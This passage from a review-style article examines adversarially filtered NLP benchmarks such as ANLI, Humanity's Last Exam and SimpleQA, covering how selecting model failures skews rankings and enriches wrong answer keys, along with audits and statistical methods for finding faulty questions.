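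Stronger target models produced tests that were harder for nearly every model. Most of the 18 models scored 80–90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The rankings also changed with the target, most of all on SNLI and MultiNLI. A model typically fell several places when the test was filtered with that same model, and none rose.

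We should expect some of this instability from any very hard test. On MultiNLI, the strongest filters left all the models scoring between about 35% and 45%. If 18 models were spread evenly over that range, adjacent scores would be 0.6 points apart, while chance can move a score on 1,000 examples by three points either way. But chance would raise a model's score as often as lower it, so it can't explain why models consistently fell on the tests they had been used to filter.

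SNLI and MultiNLI record five people's labels for each test example, and Phang and colleagues also found that people agreed less on the examples that stronger filters left. This is consistent with error enrichment, though they couldn't tell whether the examples were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult enough for careless people to get wrong.

Phang and colleagues could test the 18 models on only two human-written sets, ANLI and AdversarialQA. On ANLI's second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored well below chance, most other models scored near chance, and the largest DeBERTa models did better. Only two of the models that the writers had tried to fool were among the 18, and neither was especially strong by 2021. The team concluded that they had too little evidence for a strong claim about human-written sets. In a workshop abstract with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added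 a third method, software that alters existing examples to make a model fail, and again reported unstable rankings.

### Whether selecting failures measures the right thing

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that the problem is the selection itself, not just a poor choice of target. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

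1. A benchmark is useful only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
2. To provide that evidence, the benchmark has to test the full range of language and skills that the task requires.
3. Keeping only a target's failures can remove skills that the target has mastered, even though other models may lack them.
4. A new model can then win by making different errors instead of fewer, because the questions that would expose its errors are missing.
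5. A low score proves little by itself, since any imperfect model would score zero on a test made of its own errors.

They concluded that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They also described how a developer could exploit the fourth point by training a model on text the target had never seen, so that the two models would make different mistakes.

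*Beat the AI* offers evidence on both sides of the third premise. Its team classified 100 questions from each set. Selecting failures narrowed the test in one respect. Comparison questions, which BiDAF handled badly, made up 11% of BiDAF's set but only 1% of BERT's and 3% of RoBERTa's, so a model that can't compare things would lose very little on the last two. Selecting failures also broadened the test. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD's questions but only 8% of those in BiDAF's set, which called for a wider mix of inferences.

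Defenders of the method can dispute the first premise, because they may want a test to find weaknesses rather than to rank models. RoBERTa scored 91% on MultiNLI and 22–25% on ANLI's later rounds, so the ordinary test had missed a serious weakness. Nie and colleagues hoped for a regularly renewed test, a "moving target". Such a test can find weaknesses that a fixed one misses, but it makes models harder to compare. Scores from different rounds measure different things, and each new round usually targets the best available model, which makes the test least fair to that model.

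Bowman and Dahl preferred to make ordinary tests larger, harder and more carefully checked. Such tests become expensive to build as models improve. They calculated that detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. Adversarial collection looks attractive partly because it avoids spending most of the budget on questions every model can answer.

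They did accept one adversarial design, a competition that compares how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Every model faces attacks aimed at it, so none has the advantage of answering questions designed to fool another. The success rates in *Beat the AI* are a crude version of this measure, and they rank BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa in the expected order. The organisers would have to assign writers at random and check that the failures are valid, or a model could look weak because it was assigned the best writers or the most careless ones.

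### Remedies and their limits

Using several targets reduces the bias against any one of them. Take models A and B again, each failing on half of the other's failures. If half the test comes from A's failures and half from B's, the test is fair between them, and both score 25%. But an equally good third model with independent errors would score 80%. ANLI used several RoBERTa targets, but these still had weaknesses in common. Phang and colleagues noted that a more varied group of models would cost more, and that the filter would still favour examples on which people disagree.

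Another remedy is to leave the target out of the ranking. Phang and colleagues recommended not judging a set's difficulty by the score of the model that helped create it. This is easy, but it doesn't correct the scores of models related to the target, as the example of C and D showed. It can also exclude the model that readers most want to know about. A ranking based on OpenAI's FrontierScience, for example, would have to leave out OpenAI's models.

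A third approach is to compare models with people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore, which is high when skilled people can answer a question and models can't. It builds on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The probability of a right answer is

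p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))),

where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how much skill matters on that question. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ).

Here μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above average in their own group. The bonus κ is larger when the question better separates strong answerers from weak ones. The penalty δ is meant to reflect disagreement among experts.

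Sung and colleagues compared four tests using ten models released up to 2024. TrickMe is the set of Quizbowl questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote in 2018, and AdvQA is the team's own set of 182 questions by expert trivia writers. FM2 contains statements to fact-check, and Bamboogle contains general-knowledge questions that take two steps to answer.

| Test | AdvScore | μ | κ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
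| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

A negative score means that skilled models did better than skilled people. TrickMe had the highest score when the team counted only models available in 2020, but its score fell sharply as newer models appeared. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022.

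AdvScore's main advantage over a failure filter is that a question with a wrong answer key earns no credit, because skilled people will disagree with the key too. Ambiguous questions also tend to score low, but the penalty δ has little to do with it, because the team calculates δ from the spread in experts' predicted chances of success, not from their actual answers. If a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, γ is near zero and everyone has the same predicted chance. Both δ and μ are then near zero, and the question scores low because of μ.

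AdvScore needs many human answers, ideally from experts, and its results depend on who gives them. Teams of trivia experts supplied some of the answers for AdvQA, while crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. One crowdworker replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Part of the gap between the two tests may therefore come from differences between the people who answered. AdvScore shows whether a test is hard for models as a group, but not whether it ranks them fairly. DPR, one of its ten models, was also among the systems that AdvQA's question writers could see while they worked.

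### How hard ANLI is now

ANLI has outlasted the tests it was meant to improve on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on it in November 2026 without training them for the task. The table gives the models' average accuracy over ANLI's three rounds and their accuracy on MultiNLI. The last row shows the 2019 RoBERTa model, which was trained on both datasets.

| Model | ANLI | MultiNLI |
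|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa | 56.1 | 91.0 |

ANLI can still distinguish models that score almost the same on MultiNLI. The larger OLMo model beats the smaller one by 10 points on ANLI but by only half a point on MultiNLI. Both differ from the target models, BERT and RoBERTa, much more than XLNet did, so weaknesses shared with the targets probably affect their ranking less, though nobody has measured this. Memorised examples are unlikely to explain the scores. About 70% of the passages from rounds 1 and 2 appeared in the OLMo training text that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched, but only 1–4% of the long hypotheses did.

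Both of the main adversarial sets are difficult for smaller models. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. On ANLI's third round, macro-F1 (an average over the three labels) was 46–62 without examples in the prompt and at best 67 with them. On the *Beat the AI* questions, F1 was 38–56 without examples and at best 69 with them. Phi-4's score rose from 42 to 66 with 51 short examples. Some of that gain probably came from learning how long an answer should be, since each extra word lowers the score of a correct answer written as a full sentence.

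It is harder to say how well the strongest models do. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that developers had stopped reporting natural language inference scores when they released large models, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Older results also make progress on ANLI look less steady. HyperAI's leaderboard, *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, lists a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters at 81.8%, 72.5% and 74.8% on the three rounds, an average of 76.4%, which is close to Grok 4.7's.

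On the same leaderboard, round 3 may no longer be the hardest. The fully trained BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa models of 2019 all scored lower on round 3 than on round 2, but T5 scored 2.3 points higher on round 3, and the best entry from PaLM, a much larger Google model, scored 1.4 points higher. Either gap could be due to chance, but if the reversal is real, some of round 3's extra difficulty was specific to the 2019 models.

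## Audits of published tests and their wrong answers

Comparing models' scores on a test makes sense only if the answer key is mostly right, so auditors recheck the questions after the test is published. Humanity's Last Exam is the most useful case because its makers used a strict failure filter, and at least three teams, including the makers, have looked for errors in it.

### How the makers chose the questions

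The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, ran the project. They offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Co-authorship may have mattered more to academics than the prizes, since at most 550 of the 2,500 published questions could have won one.

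Their final account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature*. Software tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models if the question had no image. To pass, a question with a written answer had to be one that every model got wrong, while a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one model at most. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the guidelines encouraged the writer to change the question, for example by changing the number of options.

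About 13,000 questions passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped the writers improve it. About 6,000 questions remained after this stage, and organisers and expert reviewers chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from them.

According to the preprint *Humanity's Last Exam*, a review takes three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify the whole solution if that would take more than five. The *Nature* paper omits the time limit but still says that reviewers were "not expected to verify the full accuracy" of the solutions. They mainly judged whether a question was precise, difficult and suitable for automatic grading.

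A writer could therefore win a prize without anyone else having reached the same answer. The prizes were safer than a bonus for each model failure, because they depended on the organisers' opinion of the question. But only 19% of the 70,000 logged attempts passed the gate. If 3% of attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, then by the error-enrichment formula, about 15% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have wrong keys.

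### The makers' audits and FutureHouse's

The makers ran two audits before release. Each covered 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, or 300 according to the preprint. Students from leading American universities worked through each question in full. When a student's answer differed from the key, the organisers, the question's writer and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the team removed or revised questions with similar faults. The final disagreement rate in the second audit was 15.4%, plus or minus about five percentage points for a sample of 200.

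Humanity's Last Exam describes this rate as in line with other well-known tests and cites ordinary datasets such as SNLI and VQA. The comparison is generous, because people often disagree about a photo caption when they read it differently, whereas the exam's rules required a single answer that experts in the field would accept.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, published a harsher verdict in July 2025, after its agent and independent experts checked the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse found that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers, or about 93, and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. It released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"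 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers on the requirement that writers produce questions the models got wrong. It argued that this encouraged trick questions that confused the writers and reviewers too. That is plausible, but an audit of the published questions can't establish it, because FutureHouse had no comparable questions from writers who weren't trying to defeat a model.

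The makers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with 18% of the answers after several reviewers had considered each question and its writer had been able to reply. The figure rose to 25% when answers disputed by only one reviewer were also counted. Both figures appear in the revised preprint and in the *Nature* paper.

Most of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for counting errors. The makers give a good reason for using several reviewers, which is that sometimes only one of them knew the decades-old paper that confirmed an answer. But a writer defending an answer also has a co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake, so discussion may leave some wrong answers in place. An estimated error rate of 18–25% seems reasonable for this group of questions.

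### Two disputed answers

One question asks how long a single-dose ampule, a small sealed glass container, remains usable after it is punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour and cites the *United States Pharmacopeia*, which sets standards for medicines. FutureHouse's auditors read the relevant chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit covers vials but not ampules, which must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. The auditors also found a likely source of the mistake in a slide from a California pharmacy regulator's meeting. A model that correctly answered "immediately" would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the screening for questions that models get wrong.

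The other question, which is harder to settle, asks what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The options are nectar, a type of pollen, fungus, a type of leaf, a type of aphid, and two combinations. The answer marked correct is nectar. According to the writer, the pollen, leaf and aphid are found only in New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies, and "several papers" record snakeflies feeding on nectar.

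The auditors couldn't find those papers. A study of the stomachs of snakeflies and their relatives had found aphids and occasionally pollen but no nectar, and a review mentioned nectar only for related insects. The auditors concluded that the literature contradicted the answer. The evidence is weaker than in the ampule case because nectar is a liquid and may leave little trace in a dead insect's stomach.

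The makers' general reply to such criticism is that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers wrongly looked for sources to support an open-ended answer. In the snakefly question, ruling out everything from New Zealand leaves only nectar and fungus, and nectar is the better guess. But the question asks what people have recorded, so without a record the key is unsupported. The ampule question's key is wrong if the auditors read the standard correctly. An error rate that counts both questions doesn't measure how many answers are false, because it mixes wrong keys with unverified ones.

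### What HLE-Verified changed

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked the entire test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and written solution. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions without changes.

They then tried to repair the faulty questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answers. Two expert teams worked independently, models generated further repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined the results. This produced 1,143 revised questions, while the other 689 remain uncertain.

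Not all of the 1,832 answers in the last two groups are wrong. The team required positive evidence before confirming a question, so the uncertain group includes answers that may well be right but need a specialist or a source the team didn't have. Many revisions left the answer unchanged and corrected only the written solution, which graders ignore, or the notation. Formatting accounts for 95% of the faults found in the wording of computer science questions.

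The table gives accuracy on the questions without images. The "changed" columns cover only those whose wording or answer the team revised.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed, original | Changed, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
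| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Models gained 8 to 12 points overall and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. If the whole gain came from those questions, dividing the first figure by the second estimates the share of questions with a change that could affect scores. Gemini gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 on the changed questions, which gives 26%. The result is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So the team judged that about a quarter of the questions needed a change to the wording or the answer, though some of those changes were minor.

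### Testing the corrections

Models had matched the old answers to the changed questions only 8–20% of the time, so scores were almost certain to rise with new answers. But the size of the rise suggests that the new answers were not arbitrary. Seven models from six companies matched them about half the time. Most of the questions ask for a written answer, so arbitrary new answers would have left scores near zero.

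This could mean that the new keys are right, or that the experts leaned towards the models' answers when choosing them, and we can't tell which from the scores. After revision, all seven models score between 43% and 52% on the changed questions. Their overall scores imply a much wider range on the unchanged questions, from about 24% to 48%. Grok 4.1 Fast is far behind the other models on the unchanged questions but nearly level with them on the changed ones.

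One innocent explanation is that a question with a wrong answer key could pass the original gate without being hard, so correcting the key may reveal an easy question that most strong models can answer. But the same pattern would appear if the team had adopted answers on which the models agreed. The experts had the final say, and the team told them to treat models' answers only as supporting evidence, but an unsure expert may still find it hard to ignore several models that agree.

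The method also finds a wrong answer key more easily when models disagree with it, because repeated failure by strong models could prompt experts to look at the question again. Correcting wrong keys that the models happened to match would lower scores, as some of the new labels did when Guo rescored ImageNet-Hard, so Zhai and colleagues' gains may be too large.

Alibaba also builds the Qwen models, so it has an interest in how they score. But there is no sign that the revision favoured Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose overall gain of 8.2 points is the third smallest among the seven models. The revision also left the order of the models unchanged, except that it separated Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, which had tied.

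A stronger check would give the revised questions to new experts who could see neither the answer key nor any model's answer. Until then, the size of the gains is uncertain, and FutureHouse's 29% shouldn't be read as a count of false answers. The evidence that the test has a substantial error rate is much firmer, because its own makers estimate it at 15% overall and 18% in the health-related subjects. The ranking of these seven models also seems fairly reliable.

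### SimpleQA and its revision

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, had a weaker requirement that models fail but a stricter check of the answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had writers judge four OpenAI models' answers to each new question, and at least one answer had to be wrong. A second person then answered the question without seeing the writer's answer, and the team kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

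To estimate the remaining errors, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. Software marked 56 of these answers as wrong. The team blamed the software for 15 of them and the third person for 13. The other 28 exposed real faults in the test, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying. The team therefore estimated an error rate of about 3%. The method would miss any mistake that all three people shared.

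Google researchers later cut the set to 1,000 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The score combines the model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it tried to answer.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Remove shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
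| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI companies' use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team removed 77% of the questions, mostly for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. It removed only 145 for ambiguity or conflicting sources, which is 12% of the 1,218 questions that had reached this stage and four times Wei and colleagues' estimate for the whole set.

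Part of the difference comes from stricter rules. For example, the team removed a numerical question if the sources' answers fell outside a 5% margin. But earlier steps had also favoured questions that models got wrong. When several questions shared a source, the team preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and it favoured hard questions again when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics. We expect this to have raised the share of faulty questions, although the published figures don't show by how much.

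Cleaning the answers raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points, so some of the test's difficulty had come from faulty answers. The team then removed 73 easy questions to restore some of the difficulty. Filtering after cleaning is much safer than filtering before it. Removing so few questions could increase the share of any remaining errors by at most about one-fourteenth.

Haas and colleagues also found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspected poorly designed incentives for the writers, though OpenAI hadn't released information on who wrote which questions. As with ANLI's repeated tricks, the answers may all be correct, but the repetition gives one obscure subject a lot of weight in the test.

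Google, like Alibaba, revised a test that people use to score its models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new version, ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It had also led on the original, so the revision didn't create its lead.

### Using models' scores to find faulty questions

Having experts check every question is expensive, so some auditors first look for suspicious patterns in models' results. On a sound question, stronger models usually match the answer key more often than weaker ones, however hard the question is. If the key is wrong, the pattern can reverse, because weak models sometimes make the same mistake as the writer and strong models rarely do. A filter that selects questions models fail can't detect this difference, because it records only that they failed.

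One of the statistics that Truong and colleagues used to flag questions is whether success on a question goes with a higher total score. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a full curve to each question. They added two quantities to the formula for the probability of a right answer that AdvScore uses:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

As before, β is the model's skill, θ is the question's difficulty and γ is how much skill matters. The new quantity c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and calculated

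Δ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1).

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which measures how well a curve predicts the models' results. If Δ is positive, the curve on which strong models fail fits better, so the question is suspicious.

Suppose 5% of weak models and 40% of strong ones give the answer in the key. Most models fail, but stronger models do better, so the question is probably just hard. If 60% of weak models and 5% of strong ones match the key, stronger models do worse, and someone should check the key.

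Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven tests, and 874 questions had a positive Δ, which marked them as suspicious. They then used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' assessments of whether each answer key was right. By this standard, 81% of the suspicious questions had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key after subjective cases were excluded.

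Those percentages are probably too favourable, because strong models both flagged the questions and judged whether the flags were correct. Removing GPT-5.4's own results from the analysis barely changed which questions were flagged, but models from different companies can share a misconception. If strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option while weak ones guess, a question with a correct answer key looks the same as one with a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat the results as a list of questions for people to review, not as corrections.

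The method also works poorly on a new test made only of questions that models got wrong, because it needs some models to answer correctly. Land and Bikel had to set aside questions on which every model gave the same answer. When Humanity's Last Exam came out, the best models scored about 8%, which left little difference between strong and weak models to analyse. Scores now vary enough to try the method on that test, although Land and Bikel didn't include it. The method would still work poorly on the hard questions in ELAIPBench, which almost every model gets wrong.

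The number of models also matters. By the GPT-5.4 standard, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had wrong answer keys when all 114 models were used, compared with 71% when only seven were used.

### Tests built without a failure filter

If failure filters cause wrong keys, tests built without one should have fewer. The available estimates don't show a simple pattern.

| Test | Models that had to fail | Estimated faults | What counted as a fault |
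|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All, or all but one | 15.4% | Experts still disagreed with the key after discussion |
| SimpleQA | At least one of four | About 3% | A third person's answer exposed a problem |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | None | 5–9% | Reviewers judged the question invalid |

The range for GSM8K comes from Truong and colleagues, who estimate that about 5% of questions are faulty but also count 88 faulty questions out of 997. Both figures are higher than the reported rate for SimpleQA, even though SimpleQA used a failure filter. SimpleQA's independent second answers probably lowered its error rate more than its weak filter raised it. The subjects also differ, since it is easier to check where a professor got a degree than an unpublished finding in chemistry.

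Counts of suspicious questions are even harder to compare. Land and Bikel found that 4% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, looked suspicious. That test includes only questions that two other experts answered correctly, so a low error rate would make sense. But fewer than 1% of the questions in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K looked suspicious, although reviewers had judged 5–9% of the original questions faulty. Either the statistical method misses many faults, or the rewriting into multiple choice removed some.

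Wrong keys can also come from a test's design or from older datasets. Land and Bikel's method marked 32% of the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench as suspicious. The task in that test is to pick the better of two replies, and its builders made the worse reply by inserting errors into a good one. They then compared short correct replies with long flawed ones, and a reader might reasonably prefer the long one. Other tests contained wrong keys that had been copied from older datasets without being rechecked.

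A fairer comparison would use questions from one test. Humanity's Last Exam logged about 57,000 attempts that failed its filter because models answered them too well. Experts could check a random sample of these and a sample of those that passed, without knowing which were which. This would show how much the filter raised the error rate above the writers' original rate. It still wouldn't show whether the prizes made writers careless, because every writer was trying to win one.

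### Reading scores below the ceiling

Wrong keys limit the score even a perfect model can reach. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches one by luck, it scores 84.6%. The limit for Humanity's Last Exam is less exact because some of those keys are disputed rather than false, and about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, where the model could match a wrong key by luck.

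This limit mattered little when the best models scored 8%. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 25.3% in the *Nature* paper, and Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original text-only questions. Dividing Gemini's score by 0.846 gives a rough estimate of 47.8% for its accuracy on questions with sound answer keys, close to the 48.2% it scored on the revised set. Stronger models have come out since, so the limit now matters more.

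Near the highest achievable score, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in error rates. If faulty questions limit scores to 84.6%, a model that scores 80% gets 5.4% of the sound questions wrong, while one that scores 84% gets only 0.7% wrong. A similar problem has occurred on GSM8K, where many models score close to the maximum. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second after the faulty ones were corrected or removed. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are much lower, which helps explain why its revision barely affected the ranking.

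A score above the limit would be a warning sign, because a model that keeps matching wrong keys may have been trained on them. Land and Bikel found a possible case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' replies. On tests of which reply is better, its choices matched 78% of the suspicious keys, compared with about 38% for similar models. They couldn't inspect its training data, and it might instead have learned the habits of the people or software that wrote the keys.

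Researchers can use the private questions for Humanity's Last Exam to check directly for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the public answer keys should do noticeably worse on private questions of similar difficulty. The makers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. They expect researchers to move to it once models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.
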